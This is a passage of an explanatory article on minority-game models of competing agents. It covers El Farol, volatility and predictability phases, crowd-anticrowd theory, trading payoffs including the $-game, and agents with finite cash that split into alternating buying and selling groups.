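# Competition among agents with finite capital: minority-game models of financial markets, traffic and communication networks

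## How does the minority game work?

The minority game is a mathematical model of competition for something that loses value when too many people want it at once. In each round, many agents simultaneously choose between two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. The physicists Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced the game in 1997. Researchers have since used it and its many variants to study financial markets, road traffic and communication networks.

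Agents in the original game have unlimited resources. Later versions limit these resources in one of three ways: an agent's cash can run short, its wealth can grow or shrink with its success, or its holdings can be capped. The effect of each limit can be seen only by comparison with the original game, so the original game comes first.

### The El Farol bar

The game grew out of a puzzle that the economist W. Brian Arthur posed in *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality* (1994) about a bar in Santa Fe, New Mexico, that offered Irish music on Thursday nights. Each week, 100 people decide whether to go, without consulting one another. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 turn up. Their only information is the attendance in past weeks.

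Suppose there were a correct way to forecast attendance and everybody used it. All hundred people would go if the forecast was 40, and nobody would go if it was 80. People who share a forecast act alike, so attendance can only be 0 or 100, always on the opposite side of 60 from the forecast. In a later note, *The El Farol Bar Problem*, Arthur compares this to the Liar's Paradox. People could avoid the contradiction by randomising, and Arthur points out an equilibrium in which each person predicts a crowd of more than 60 four times in ten and a smaller one six times in ten. But he adds that this does not explain how people with ordinary, subjective reasoning would reach that equilibrium.

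Arthur answered with a simulation. He wrote several dozen simple predictors ("the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks", "the same as five weeks ago") and gave each agent a few at random. Each week, every agent acted on whichever of its predictors had the best record so far. Average attendance settled at 60. About 40% of the predictors in use forecast more than 60 and the rest forecast less, although the predictors in each group kept changing. Arthur argued that imbalances correct themselves. If 70% of active predictors forecast a crowd for a while, only 30 people would come, and the records of predictors with forecasts near 30 would improve. He had no proof of this, and he noted that it fails if every available predictor forecasts below 60, since then everyone always goes.

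Researchers still use the puzzle. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) assigns a reward to an evening in an uncrowded bar and a penalty to an evening in a crowded one. It describes the same pattern, in which attendance hovers around the threshold with large swings from week to week, and the minority game is mostly about those swings.

### The rules

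Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, moved the threshold to one half, which makes the two sides interchangeable, and cut the public information down to a record of which side won. In the notation that later became common, the rules are:

- There are N agents. N is odd, so one side is always smaller.
- In each round every agent picks a side: buy (+1) or sell (−1). The sum of all the choices is the excess demand, A, which is the number of buyers minus the number of sellers. If A is positive the sellers win, and if it is negative the buyers win.
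- Everyone then learns which side won, but not by how much. The public history is the list of winners in the last m rounds, and it can take P = 2^m different values.
- A strategy is a table that prescribes a choice for each of those P histories. With m = 3 the table has eight rows, and there are 2^8 = 256 possible strategies. With m = 5 there are more than four billion.
- Before the first round each agent draws S strategies at random, and it keeps them for the whole game.
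- After each round every agent gives a point to each of its strategies that pointed to the winning side, whether or not it used that strategy. In the next round it uses the one with the most points and tosses a coin if there is a tie.

Challet and Zhang call the points that strategies receive "virtual". An agent earns a real point only when it is on the winning side.

### Four rounds by hand

With m = 1, the public history is only the last winning side, so there are P = 2 possible histories and four strategies: repeat (choose the side that won last time), switch (choose the side that lost), always buy, and always sell. In this example, five agents have two strategies each. Agent 1 has repeat and always buy, agent 2 has repeat and always sell, agent 3 has switch and always buy, agent 4 has switch and repeat, and agent 5 has always buy and always sell. All scores start at zero. The first round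 has no previous winner, so its history is arbitrarily set to "sell". An asterisk marks a choice made by coin toss.

| Round | Last winner | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | A | Winner | Scores after the round (repeat / switch / always buy / always sell) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sell | buy* | sell | buy | buy* | sell* | +1 | sell | 1 / 0 / 0 / 1 |
| 2 | sell | sell | sell | buy | sell | sell | −3 | buy | 1 / 1 / 1 / 1 |
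| 3 | buy | buy | sell* | sell* | buy* | sell* | −1 | buy | 2 / 1 / 2 / 1 |
| 4 | buy | buy | buy | buy | buy | buy | +5 | sell | 2 / 2 / 2 / 2 |

In round 1 the agents split almost evenly, and selling wins. Round 2 opens with the same history. The two strategies that gave "sell" are now ahead, and every agent that owns one of them uses it, so four of the five agents sell and selling loses. Rounds 3 and 4 follow the same pattern after a "buy" history, except that in round 4 all five agents buy and nobody wins. After round 4 the scores are level and the last winning side is "sell" again, so the cycle can start over.

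Each of the four strategies was right in two of the four rounds, yet each of the five agents won only once. The difference arises because agents score an unused strategy as if using it would have left A unchanged, but in a game this small one agent's choice often decides which side is the minority.

### Volatility, waste and predictability

Over a long game A averages roughly zero, because nothing distinguishes buying from selling. The main measure is the volatility, σ², which is the variance of A. It is usually compared with the volatility of a population that tosses coins, which Hart and Johnson calculate under both common conventions in *Crowd-Anticrowd Theory of Multi-Agent Minority Games*. A random choice of +1 or −1 has a variance of 1, and the variances of independent choices add up, so A has variance N, or 1 per agent. Some papers track the number of buyers instead, which is (N +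 A)/2 and so has a quarter of the variance, N/4, or 1/4 per agent. With 101 agents tossing coins, the number of buyers has a standard deviation of about 5. In the table above, the squares of A are 1, 9, 1 and 25. Their mean is 9, or 1.8 per agent, so the agents did nearly twice as badly in those four rounds as they would on average by tossing coins.

Volatility measures waste, because at most (N − 1)/2 agents can win a round, and the larger the imbalance A, the fewer win. This is easiest to see in a common variant where payoffs grow with the imbalance, so that an agent that chose a (which is +1 or −1) receives −aA. Yeung and Zhang (2008), in *Minority Games*, add this up over all agents and get −A². The agents as a group therefore lose in every round, and their average combined loss per round is exactly σ². They lose even with perfect coordination, since the sum of an odd number of ±1s cannot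 be zero. Under the original scoring no agent loses points, but the average agent still earns less than half a point per round. The game's qualitative behaviour is much the same under both payoffs.

Volatility alone does not reveal whether the swings follow a pattern. For that there is the predictability, H. For each of the P possible histories, take the average of A over all the rounds that followed that history. Square it, and average the squares over the histories:

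H = (1/P) Σ ⟨A | μ⟩²

where μ runs over the histories. Suppose A averages +4 after half of the histories and −4 after the other half. The overall average is zero, but H is 16, and a newcomer who sold after the first kind and bought after the second would make money. When H is zero, no table of that memory length gives any edge. If all histories are equally common, σ² is the sum of H and the average scatter of A around its mean for each history, so H is the part of the volatility that someone could in principle foresee.

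De Martino and Marsili, in *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, use a similar pair of measures for roads and ecosystems. H shows whether some resources are overused on average, and the other measures how much the load on them fluctuates.

### Two phases

Savit, Manuca and Riolo, in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, simulated 101 agents with two strategies each and varied the memory m, with 32 runs at each value. At short memories, the volatility was far higher than if the agents had chosen by coin toss, and it varied widely between runs. It fell as m grew, reached a minimum below the coin-toss level at m = 6, and then rose slowly back towards that level. They repeated this with other population sizes, and the curves of σ²/N coincided when plotted against the information ratio α = P/N, where P = 2^m. Doubling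 the number of agents therefore has the same effect on the volatility per agent as shortening the memory by one round.

The patterns in the record of winning sides change along with the volatility. In the 101-agent game with m = 4, each side won half the time after every one of the 16 possible histories, so the record was useless to the agents. It was still not random, because histories of five rounds contained clues to the next winning side, but agents with a memory of four could not use them. With m = 6, some histories clearly favoured one side, and some agents won more than half of their rounds.

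The critical point is the value of α at which H first reaches zero as agents join. Savit and colleagues found the lowest volatility near α = 0.5, but they had tried only whole numbers for m. In *The Structure of Adaptive Competition in Minority Games*, Manuca, Li and colleagues interpolated between whole numbers and got a value closer to 1/3. An analytic solution in *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* gives 0.3374 for two strategies per agent, with H positive above that value and zero at and below it. For agents that remember five rounds (P = 32), the threshold is about 95 agents. The critical point is a property of large populations, and the five-agent game above, where α is 0.4, is much too small to have one.

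With fewer agents than the threshold, patterns remain, and the agents together do better than coin tossers. This advantage fades when P is very large compared with N, because the agents then behave almost as if they were choosing at random. With more agents than the threshold, the patterns vanish, but the agents don't do worse than coin tossers until the game is a little further past the threshold. At m = 5, for example, the 101-agent game had already lost its patterns, but its volatility was still below the coin-toss level. At a fixed memory, the typical size of A grows in proportion to N in the crowded phase, whereas for coin tossers it grows only with the square root of N.

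Moro's introductory guide, *The Minority Game*, points out that the crowded phase is efficient in the economist's sense, because the public record holds nothing to exploit, but inefficient in the everyday sense, because it wastes the most. The analytic solution helps to explain this by showing that the agents' learning drives H towards its minimum, while nothing in the rules drives down σ². Agents can therefore keep competing away whatever they can predict while their combined losses grow.

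More strategies per agent make the problem worse. Yeung and Zhang report that the critical value of α rises by about 0.5 for each strategy beyond two, so crowding begins in smaller populations. Challet and Zhang had earlier found a similar effect in simulations of 1,001 agents with two to nine strategies each. Agents with more strategies generally did worse, which they put down to confusion, as agents kept switching to whichever strategy had just pulled ahead.

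Their interpretation of memory has held up less well. They described agents with a longer memory as having bigger "brains" and coping better with one another. But Moro reports that when Andrea Cavagna replaced the true history with a random string, the same for all agents, volatility and predictability hardly changed. So the agents do not coordinate by learning from the past. The length of the history matters because it determines how many situations the agents can distinguish, and a shared random signal works equally well. Some features do depend on the true history, including the regular cycles of the crowded phase.

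### Crowds and anticrowds

Savit and colleagues explain the large swings with an argument that the four-round table illustrates on a small scale. In a very large population with two strategies per agent and a short memory, choices are close to even the first time a given history appears. If "buy" wins, every strategy that prescribed buying after that history gains a point, and agents prefer those strategies when the history returns. An agent will then sell only if both of its strategies prescribe selling, which has a one-in-four chance. So about 75% of the agents buy, buying loses, the strategies that prescribed selling catch up, and choices are close to even again at the third appearance. With 1,001 agents, the 75% majority has about 250 more agents than an even split would give it, whereas coin tossing typically produces a deviation of about 16.

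The mechanism works only if strategies keep their ranking until the same history recurs, which takes about 2^m rounds. Manuca and colleagues point out that every other history in between also changes the scores. If the memory is long, these changes scramble the ranking before the history recurs, and the stampede never forms. Their rough estimate is that the changeover happens when 2^m is about equal to N, which is the right order of magnitude.

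Hart and Johnson give a more general account in terms of crowds and anticrowds. A crowd is a group of agents that all use the same strategy, and so act together whatever the history. An anticrowd is a group that uses the opposite strategy. With m = 2, a table that prescribes "buy" after all four histories is the opposite of one that prescribes "sell" after all four, and agents who follow them cancel each other out. Two tables that agree on half of the histories are unrelated, and their followers neither reinforce nor cancel one another on average. The game behaves nearly the same if agents draw only from a reduced set of 2P strategies, any two of which are either opposite or unrelated. At m = 8, this set has 512 strategies, compared with about 10^77 in the full set. The scale for crowding is therefore set by P rather than by the number of possible tables.

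Each pair of opposite strategies adds its own random step to the number of buyers. If n agents use one strategy and n′ use its opposite, the pair contributes (n − n′)²/4 to the variance. A crowd of 60 facing an anticrowd of 10 contributes 625, while two groups of 35 contribute nothing. When agents have a short memory, there are few strategies, so almost every agent has a good one and hardly any have to use its opposite. Crowds are therefore large and unopposed. As memory grows, fewer agents have the current best strategy and more have to use low-scoring ones, including its opposite. The two groups become closer in size, and volatility falls. With a very long memory, hardly any two agents share a strategy or hold opposite ones, so there are almost no crowds for anticrowds to cancel, and volatility returns to the coin-toss level.

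In *Crowd-anticrowd theory of the Minority Game*, Hart, Jefferies and colleagues checked this formula against simulations of 101 agents with two, three or four strategies each. The formula fitted well at every memory length, but they took the group sizes from the simulation itself, so the fit checks the formula's arithmetic more than it tests a prediction. They also derived two limiting curves for short memories without using simulated group sizes, and the volatilities from separate runs mostly fell between these curves.

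Agents could avoid much of this waste if they allowed for their own effect on A. Under the payoff −aA, a strategy earns one unit less per round when used than it appears to earn when unused, because the agent's own order adds to the side it joins. *Statistical mechanics of systems with heterogeneous agents* compares the game with its Nash equilibria, in which no agent could do better by changing only its own behaviour. Agents lose far more in the ordinary game than in these equilibria because they ignore their own impact.

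### Speculators and producers

The players in a minority game always lose as a group, which makes it an odd model of a market that people join by choice. *Minority Games and stylized facts* raises this objection and answers that the money must come from participants who have other reasons to trade.

In *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, Challet, Marsili and Zhang divide the population into speculators and producers. Speculators are the agents described so far, who hold several strategies, switch between them and trade only to profit. Producers hold a single strategy and always follow it, because they use the market for hedging, financing or other ordinary business. Their fixed behavior creates patterns in A that speculators exploit.

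One experiment started with 641 speculators, each with two opposite strategies, and 256 possible histories, then added producers a few at a time. At first the speculators removed every pattern. They lost money, though less as more producers arrived, and the producers broke even. Past a critical number of producers, the speculators could no longer remove all the patterns, and producers lost money while some speculators made a profit. Speculators gain on average only if there are at least about 1.87 producers for every possible history, which is close to 480 producers here. The 1.87 ratio is specific to speculators with opposite strategies.

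Challet and colleagues call the relationship a symbiosis because speculators need the producers' patterns, and producers lose less when speculators trade against those patterns. *From Minority Games to real markets* uses the same word and finds that adding speculators makes the market less predictable, while adding producers makes it more predictable. The term is a little generous, because total gains still equal −σ². Any profit the speculators make therefore comes from the producers, and the model doesn't include whatever makes these losses worthwhile to them.

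No agent in this basic game, whether speculator or producer, can run out of money. Manuca and colleagues describe the game as a toy market in widgets, in which each agent has "an indefinite supply of money and widgets" and buys or sells exactly one widget per round. Scores determine which strategy an agent uses, but not how much it trades. An agent that has lost a thousand rounds in a row still trades one widget in the next, and moves A as much as the most successful agent does.

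## Is trading a minority game?

To turn the minority game into a market, modellers add a price. Under the usual rule, the logarithm of the price moves in proportion to excess demand:

log p(t+1) − log p(t) = A(t)/λ

Here p(t) is the price that traders see when they choose in round t, and p(t+1) is the price after their orders arrive. The constant λ is the liquidity. The larger it is, the less a given surplus of orders moves the price. With λ = 100, five surplus buyers raise the price by about 5%.

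De Martino and Marsili derive the rule from a simple auction. Each buyer offers €1, and each seller offers €1 worth of the asset at the old price. The price that balances the two sides is the old price times (N + A)/(N − A). If A is small compared with N, the logarithm of that ratio is close to 2A/N, so λ is N/2. Many other models assume the rule and add a market-maker, a dealer who takes the other side of any surplus orders. The direction of the effect is well documented. Andersen and Sornette's *The $-Game* cites work by Chordia and colleagues showing that surplus buy orders went with rising prices for New York Stock Exchange stocks from 1988 to 1998.

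The rule suggests a quick argument for the minority payoff. Sellers benefit from the high price when buyers outnumber them, and buyers benefit from the low price when sellers outnumber them. *Instability and Information* (2015) asks, "High or low with respect to what?" In *Induced Minority Dynamics in a Stock Market Model*, Li and Savit work out what a trader's cash and shares are worth right after a trade. If the trade goes through at the new price, their total value doesn't change, because a buyer swaps cash for shares worth the same amount. If it goes through at the old price, buyers gain when the price rises, which happens when they are in the majority, so neither case rewards the minority.

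A trader profits from being in the minority only after closing the position. *Designing agent-based market models*, by Jefferies and Johnson, gives the example of a trader who has 100 in cash when the price is 10. If most others are selling, the trader buys at 9, sells at 10 in the next round and ends with 101. If most others are buying, the trader buys at 11, sells at 10 and ends with 99. The minority wins only because the price returns to 10 in both cases. Jefferies and Johnson also describe a trader who keeps buying while the crowd sells and the price falls. That trader wins every round of the minority game but ends up with a large holding worth very little.

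### What the trader expects

So whether it pays to be in the minority depends on what the price does next. Marsili (2001), in *Market mechanism and expectations in minority and majority games*, made this the basis of a derivation. A purchase in round t makes money if the price rises in the following round, so its payoff is proportional to A(t+1), which nobody knows yet. Suppose that the trader expects the next move to be some multiple of the last one, −φA(t). The expected payoff of an action a(t), which is +1 for buying and −1 for selling, is then

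−φ a(t)A(t)

A trader who expects the last move to reverse has a positive φ, which gives the minority-game payoff. The literature calls such traders contrarians, or fundamentalists if they expect the reversal because they think the price stays close to some true value. Trend followers expect the move to continue, so their φ is negative and the same formula gives the majority-game payoff.

Either expectation can be self-fulfilling. Li and Savit report that in a majority game where agents respond to the actual record of winners, one side soon wins every round. The price would then keep moving in one direction, as trend followers expect. In the minority game, price moves tend to reverse.

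When both types trade in the same market, the larger group sets the pattern. De Martino and Marsili show this for agents with no public information, who learn only from how buying and selling have scored. If 600 of 1,000 agents are trend followers, all 600 end up on one side and the 400 contrarians on the other, so A stays at +200 or −200 permanently. Both groups score points every round, since the trend followers are in the majority and the contrarians in the minority. But if A stays at +200, the price keeps rising and the contrarians lose money by selling.

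When agents use strategy tables and public information, a market of mostly contrarians still has an unpredictable phase. This phase shrinks as trend followers join and disappears when they make up half the population. Li and Savit found a similar threshold in a game that rewards the majority in some rounds, chosen at random, and the minority in the rest. The dip in volatility typical of the minority game disappeared once the share of rounds rewarding the majority rose to slightly less than half.

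*Network versus market information in coupled opinion-return dynamics* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different kind of model. Trend followers outscore contrarians when contrarians are few but score lower when contrarians are many, and the two do about equally well when the mix is balanced. According to empirical work reviewed in *The Self-Organized Criticality Paradigm in Economics & Finance* (2024), real markets contain both types. Real traders can also change type, which these models mostly rule out. De Martino and Marsili describe one exception, in which every agent follows small price moves and bets against large ones, so trends form and then break up.

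### The $-game

In the $-game, Andersen and Sornette drop the expectation and score each action by what the price does next. They argue that a trader who buys just before the price turns upwards should be in the minority, while one who buys in the middle of a rise should be in the majority. A good strategy therefore has to switch between the two.

| Game | Payoff of action a(t) | Rewards |
|---|---|---|
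| Minority game | −a(t)A(t) | opposing the current crowd |
| Majority game | a(t)A(t) | joining the current crowd |
| $-game | a(t)A(t+1) | anticipating the next crowd |

The three payoffs can rank the same trades in three different orders. In the example below, the price starts at 100 and λ is 100, so a payoff of 1 in the $-game is a gain of about 1%. The last three columns give the score for buying in each round.

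| Round | A | Price after the round | Minority game | Majority game | $-game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +5 | 105.1 | −5 | +5 | +3 |
| 2 | +3 | 108.3 | −3 | +3 | −7 |
| 3 | −7 | 101.0 | +7 | −7 | +5 |
| 4 | +5 | 106.2 | −5 | +5 | not yet known |

Of the first three purchases, the one in round 1 ranks worst by the minority payoff, best by the majority payoff and in the middle by the $-game payoff. It was a decent trade, made at 105.1 just before the price rose to 108.3. The bad purchase was the one in round 2, after which the price fell by 7%. The $-game payoff has the same sign as the majority payoff when the price keeps moving in the same direction, and the same sign as the minority payoff when the price reverses.

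Andersen and Sornette also ran an ordinary minority game with 501 agents and tracked the value of each agent's cash and shares. The agent with the best minority score consistently did badly in money terms, and the one with the worst score did relatively well. This was a single illustrative run, but it shows that an agent can do well by one measure and badly by the other.

When agents in the $-game could open a new position every round without limit, the price went to infinity or zero within a few tens or hundreds of rounds, whatever the settings. Once most agents are buying, their purchases push up the price, the rise improves the score of buying, and they buy again. Andersen and Sornette call this group a "stubborn majority", which profits at the market-maker's expense. They compare its behaviour to the speculation before the crash of 1929. The runaway stops if each agent can hold only one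 position at a time. Jefferies and Johnson found the same instability when they scored strategies by the wealth of an accumulated position.

### Opening and closing a position

The agents of the $-game value each trade as if they could close it in the next round, but they never have to do so. Challet and Galla, in *Price return auto-correlation and predictability in agent-based models of financial markets*, follow a trader who does close. The trader takes a position a in round t and reverses it with the opposite order, −a, in a later round t′. In the same units as above, the gain is

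−aA(t) − (−a)A(t′) + a[A(t) + A(t+1) + … + A(t′−1)]

The first two terms are minority payoffs, one for the opening order and one for the closing order. The bracket is the price change between the two decisions.

A trader who buys in round 1 of the table and sells in round 3 loses 4 because both trades are on the same side as the crowd. The price was 100 when the trader decided to buy and 108.3 when the trader decided to sell, a gain of 8 on paper. But so many others were buying in round 1 that the trader paid 105.1, about 5 more than expected. Most others were also selling in round 3, so the trader received only 101.0, about 7 less than expected.

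The jump in round 1 raised the quoted price as well as the price the trader paid, so the opening cost of 5 is also included in the paper gain of 8, and the two 5s cancel. Measured from the price paid, the trader gained 3 while holding the position in round 2 and lost 7 when closing it. The opening term is therefore a cost only relative to the price the trader saw when deciding, though anyone testing a strategy on past data is likely to use that price.

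*Inter-pattern speculation* (Challet, 2005) extends the argument to markets where orders arrive one at a time. Other people's orders go through between a trader's decision and the trade itself, and they move the price. The trader loses if most of those orders are on the same side as the trader's own and gains if most are on the opposite side, so this delay also produces minority payoffs. While the trader holds the position, the gain depends on what others do later. Challet describes this part as a delayed majority game in which the trader doesn't participate, because someone who is only holding places no orders.

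This is also Challet's objection to the $-game. Its agents must trade in every round, so A(t+1) includes each agent's own next order. An agent that buys twice in a row counts the price rise caused by its second purchase as profit on the first, and the stubborn majority does this on a large scale.

In *Real payoffs and virtual trading in agent based market models*, Ferreira and Marsili compared the ordinary $-game with a version in which every agent had to undo its trade in the next round. Half of the agents opened positions in even rounds and the other half in odd ones. In the ordinary game, price moves tended to continue and each agent settled on one strategy, much as in a majority game. The modified game behaved much like a minority game, in that volatility had the familiar dip and agents kept switching strategies. With many agents, however, some predictability remained, whereas the minority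 game has none.

Requiring agents to reverse every trade helps produce price reversals, but it can't be the whole explanation, because agents with the majority payoff still behaved like majority players under the same requirement. The experiment provides good evidence about traders who close their positions after one round, but little about those who hold for a hundred.

Li and Savit reached minority behaviour without forcing anyone to close. They started from a game that rewards agents for doing what the majority does one round later, which on its own leaves nearly everyone on the same side. Then they gave each agent a fixed opinion of what the asset is worth and did not let it buy above that value or sell below it. Suppose the price rises from 100 to 105. Agents who value the asset at 102 could buy but not sell before the rise, and now they can sell but not buy. This shifts the balance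 towards selling, so the next move is more likely to be down, and a strategy that recommended selling during the rise gets the reward. Roughly,

A(t+1) ≈ A(t)(1 − d/λ)

where d measures how densely the agents' valuations are packed around the price. Minority behaviour was strongest at d/λ of about 1.3, where Li and Savit put its share at 78% for agents with long memories. Above 2, each swing was larger than the one before until the number of traders limited it, and the minority pattern was lost.

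### Why would anyone play?

Even where the minority payoff fits, the players lose as a group, so speculators need a reason to take part. One reason is the presence of producers, whose losses can fund speculators' profits. Producers have also been used in models outside markets. *Complex dynamics in the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick game* (2026) studies a game with payoffs between pairs of players, and includes both producers and speculators who play only above a payoff threshold.

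Another answer is to let speculators stay out. The obvious rule is that an agent plays only while at least one of its strategies has a positive score. *Minority Games and stylized facts* reports that with many speculators and no producers, about 75% of the speculators keep playing under this rule even though they lose money. An agent that enters and later leaves is also guaranteed a loss, because it is out of the market while its score rises above zero but playing while the score falls back below zero. The paper instead requires the score to exceed a threshold that rises steadily over time, partly to represent the interest the agent could earn elsewhere. With this threshold and enough speculators, the number who trade is proportional to the information that producers leave in the market.

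Without producers, a rising threshold for trading can drive every speculator out of the market. In Challet's model of traders who open and close positions, all the speculators eventually withdrew, which he thought made sense because they had no reason to trade. Those who misjudged their own effect on the price could take far longer to leave. In a mixed population, better-informed traders can profit from them in the meantime. These profits could last only if new entrants kept replacing the losers, and Challet's model has no new entrants.

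Market-makers are a less convincing source of money. They pay for the stubborn majority's profits, but a real dealer would not keep trading at a loss. Jefferies and Johnson let the market-maker lower the price when holding too much stock and raise it when short. In the $-game with one position per agent, Andersen and Sornette found that the market-maker was almost certain to win. In Li and Savit's market, the market-maker sells when agents have pushed the price up and buys when they have pushed it down. Every agent ends up in debt but keeps trading, because the model ignores bankruptcy.

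The participation objection therefore rules out a market made up only of minority-game speculators, but not the minority payoff itself, because speculators can lose to one another over short periods as long as someone else brings money into the market.

### When the minority payoff is a fair approximation

The minority game best fits a trader who gets in and out quickly. The costs of opening and closing a position arise only once each, so they matter most when the gain or loss in between has had little time to grow. Market-makers also fit, since they trade against price moves to keep their stock of assets small. Challet adds traders who place limit orders, which are offers to trade only at a better price than the current one. These orders go through only if most other people are on the opposite side.

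The payoff is also reasonable where prices tend to reverse, whether because contrarians outnumber trend followers or because traders hold firm views about value. These reversals can be strong in particular situations even when successive price moves are almost uncorrelated overall. In Challet and Galla's simulations of the predictable phase of the minority game, the overall correlation between successive moves was near zero, but it was about −0.5 when they compared only moves that followed the same public information. They note that the correlation in real markets is also close to zero beyond a few minutes, which therefore does not by itself rule out the minority game.

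The minority payoff is a poor measure of a trader's profit when assets are held for a long time, and in a bubble it can have the wrong sign. De Martino and Marsili use it throughout their review but call it "a rather crude approximation" because nobody can judge a purchase without knowing the price at which the buyer will sell.

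## What happens when each agent must balance buying and selling?

A trader who keeps buying eventually runs short of cash and has to sell something before buying again, a constraint missing from the ordinary minority game. *Temporal effects of agent aggregation in the dynamics of a competing population* (2006), by Chi Ho Yeung and K. Y. Michael Wong, adds this constraint to the game. In their model, finite capital means only that agents can run short of cash, not that they become richer or poorer.

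Requiring each agent to balance buying and selling can by itself split the agents into two groups that alternate between the two, with one group buying while the other sells. Total demand is then much steadier than if each agent chose by coin toss, although the smaller group keeps winning.

### Cash and strategy in one decision

Each agent has an amount of cash c between 0 and 1. In every round it buys with probability

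P(buy) = k f(c) + (1 − k) b

and otherwise sells. Here b is the recommendation of the agent's best strategy, 1 for buying and 0 for selling. The function f depends only on cash and has three steps:

- Below a lower threshold, f is 0, which favours selling.
- Between the two thresholds, f is 1/2, which amounts to a coin toss.
- Above an upper threshold, f is 1, which favours buying.

The weight k is the probability that an agent follows the cash rule rather than its strategy. At k = 0, the model is the ordinary minority game. At k = 0.9, an agent with plenty of cash buys with probability 0.9 even when its strategy recommends selling. If its cash lies between the thresholds, it buys with probability 0.55 when the strategy recommends buying and 0.45 when it recommends selling.

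Each trade then changes the agent's cash:

- after buying, c(t+1) = a c(t)
- after selling, c(t+1) = a c(t) + (1 − a)

The memory factor a is between 0 and 1. When a is small, cash depends almost entirely on the last trade. When a is close to 1, each trade changes cash only slightly, so it reflects many past trades.

These updates can be read as simple bookkeeping. Suppose the asset's price never changes and each agent's cash and shares are together worth 1. A buyer spends a fraction 1 − a of its cash, and a seller sells the same fraction of its shares. With a = 0.4, an agent with 0.5 in cash and 0.5 in shares moves 0.3 from one to the other in its next trade. An agent can never spend more than it has, and its total wealth stays at 1.

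For the adaptive part, the simulations used strategy tables with random starting scores. In *Effects of Diversity on Multi-agent Systems*, Wong, Lim and Gao tested such scores in the ordinary game. They gave each agent's two strategies random initial scores that add up to an odd number R, so the scores never tie and agents never need a coin toss to choose between them. Agents with the same pair of strategies also stop switching in unison, because some start with a strong preference for one strategy and need many bad rounds to abandon it. In the crowded phase, when R was comparable to the number of agents, volatility fell roughly in inverse proportion to R. Beyond the critical point, the starting scores made no difference. In the model with cash, starting scores should therefore matter most at small k, where the model most resembles the ordinary game.

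### The two-round cycle

Suppose that k is 1, so that only cash counts. An agent with a lot of cash buys, which may leave it with so little that it has to sell in the next round. The sale may in turn bring in enough cash to make it buy again. If this repeats exactly, cash alternates between a high and a low value, and the update rules give

low = a × high

high = a × low + (1 − a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives high × (1 − a²) = 1 − a. The high value is therefore 1/(1 + a), and the low value is a/(1 + a).

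The cycle can continue only if the high value of cash is above the upper threshold and the low value is below the lower one. With thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, both conditions require a < 2/3. These thresholds are only an illustration, but they reproduce the critical value of 2/3 that Yeung and Wong found. With a = 0.4, cash alternates between 0.71 and 0.29, and the cycle holds. With a = 0.8, cash would alternate between 0.56 and 0.44. The cycle breaks down because both values lie between the thresholds, where the agent tosses a coin.

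The table follows an agent that starts with 0.52 in cash, once for each value of a. An asterisk marks a coin toss.

| Round | Action, a = 0.4 | Cash afterwards | Action, a = 0.8 | Cash afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | buy* | 0.21 | buy* | 0.42 |
| 2 | sell | 0.68 | buy* | 0.33 |
| 3 | buy | 0.27 | sell | 0.47 |
| 4 | sell | 0.71 | sell* | 0.57 |
| 5 | buy | 0.28 | sell* | 0.66 |
| 6 | sell | 0.71 | buy | 0.53 |

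With a = 0.4, an agent tosses a coin once and then permanently alternates between buying and selling. Agents that bought first are then always on the opposite side from those that sold first. In this segregated phase, the agents' cash holdings at any moment cluster around two values, 0.71 and 0.29.

With a = 0.8, the agent buys and sells about equally often, but in no fixed order. Its cash stays between 0.32 and 0.68, and a forced trade returns it to the middle whenever it passes a threshold. The whole population then forms a single cluster around 0.5, which is the clustered phase.

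Ferreira and Marsili imposed a similar alternation on their agents. In the model with cash, agents reverse their trades because they run short of cash or shares, and the two groups form without anyone assigning agents to rounds.

### Why the groups end up nearly equal

The cash rule makes each agent alternate between buying and selling, but it doesn't make the two groups equal in size. If 101 agents each choose a group by coin toss, a split of 55 and 46 is ordinary. At k = 1 the split is permanent, so 55 agents buy in one round and 46 in the next. Because these agents don't react to one another, the variance of the number of buyers is 1/4 per agent, the same as for random choice.

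Now let k be slightly less than 1, so that agents occasionally follow their strategies. Take an agent with a = 0.4 and 0.71 in cash, which is due to buy. If it sells instead because its strategy calls for selling, its cash rises to 0.89. It buys in the next round and sells in the one after, and its cash soon settles back into the cycle. This one adaptive decision has moved it to the other group, so it now buys when its former group sells, and it stays there until another adaptive decision moves it back.

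When the groups are unequal, the smaller one is in the minority whether it is buying or selling, so it wins every round and the winning side alternates between buying and selling. Strategies that give the opposite of the last winning side therefore earn a point every time. Agents that follow them join the smaller group, which tends to even out the groups.

In simulations with 101 agents, Yeung and Wong found two groups trading in opposite phase and a variance below that of random choice. The variance stayed low as k approached 1 and jumped only at k = 1. The jump makes sense because moves between groups last. Even if agents follow their strategies only once in ten thousand decisions, the moves eventually add up until the groups are nearly equal. At k = 1, agents make no adaptive decisions, so the initial imbalance remains.

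This market is predictable despite its low volatility. The winning side nearly always alternates, so anyone who knows the last winner can forecast the next. In the crowded phase of the ordinary game, the swings are large and the public record doesn't help predict the winner. The pattern persists in the segregated phase because agents seldom follow their strategies, even good ones. An outsider with spare cash and shares could exploit it only on a small scale, because when the groups have 50 and 51 members, a single extra order on the winning side removes the imbalance.

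### How long a group keeps winning

A winning epoch is a run of rounds in which the same group wins. With 101 agents, it starts when the winning group has 50 members and ends when that group grows to 51, because the other group is then smaller. When adaptive decisions are rare, an epoch lasts about 5/[N(1 − k)] rounds on average, where N(1 − k) is the mean number of adaptive decisions per round. At k = 0.999, this mean is about 0.1, so a group keeps winning for about 50 rounds. At k = 0.9999, it keeps winning for about 500.

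The 5 follows from how often an adaptive decision is right. Call T the probability that an agent's best strategy recommends the winning side. During an epoch the winning side alternates, so only two histories keep coming up, one ending in "buy" and one ending in "sell". A randomly drawn strategy is right after both histories with probability 1/4, right after exactly one with probability 1/2, and wrong after both with probability 1/4. An agent with two strategies uses the one with the better record:

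| The better strategy is right after | Probability | Chance of a right decision |
|---|---|---|
| both histories | 7/16 | 1 |
| one history | 8/16 | 1/2 |
| neither history | 1/16 | 0 |

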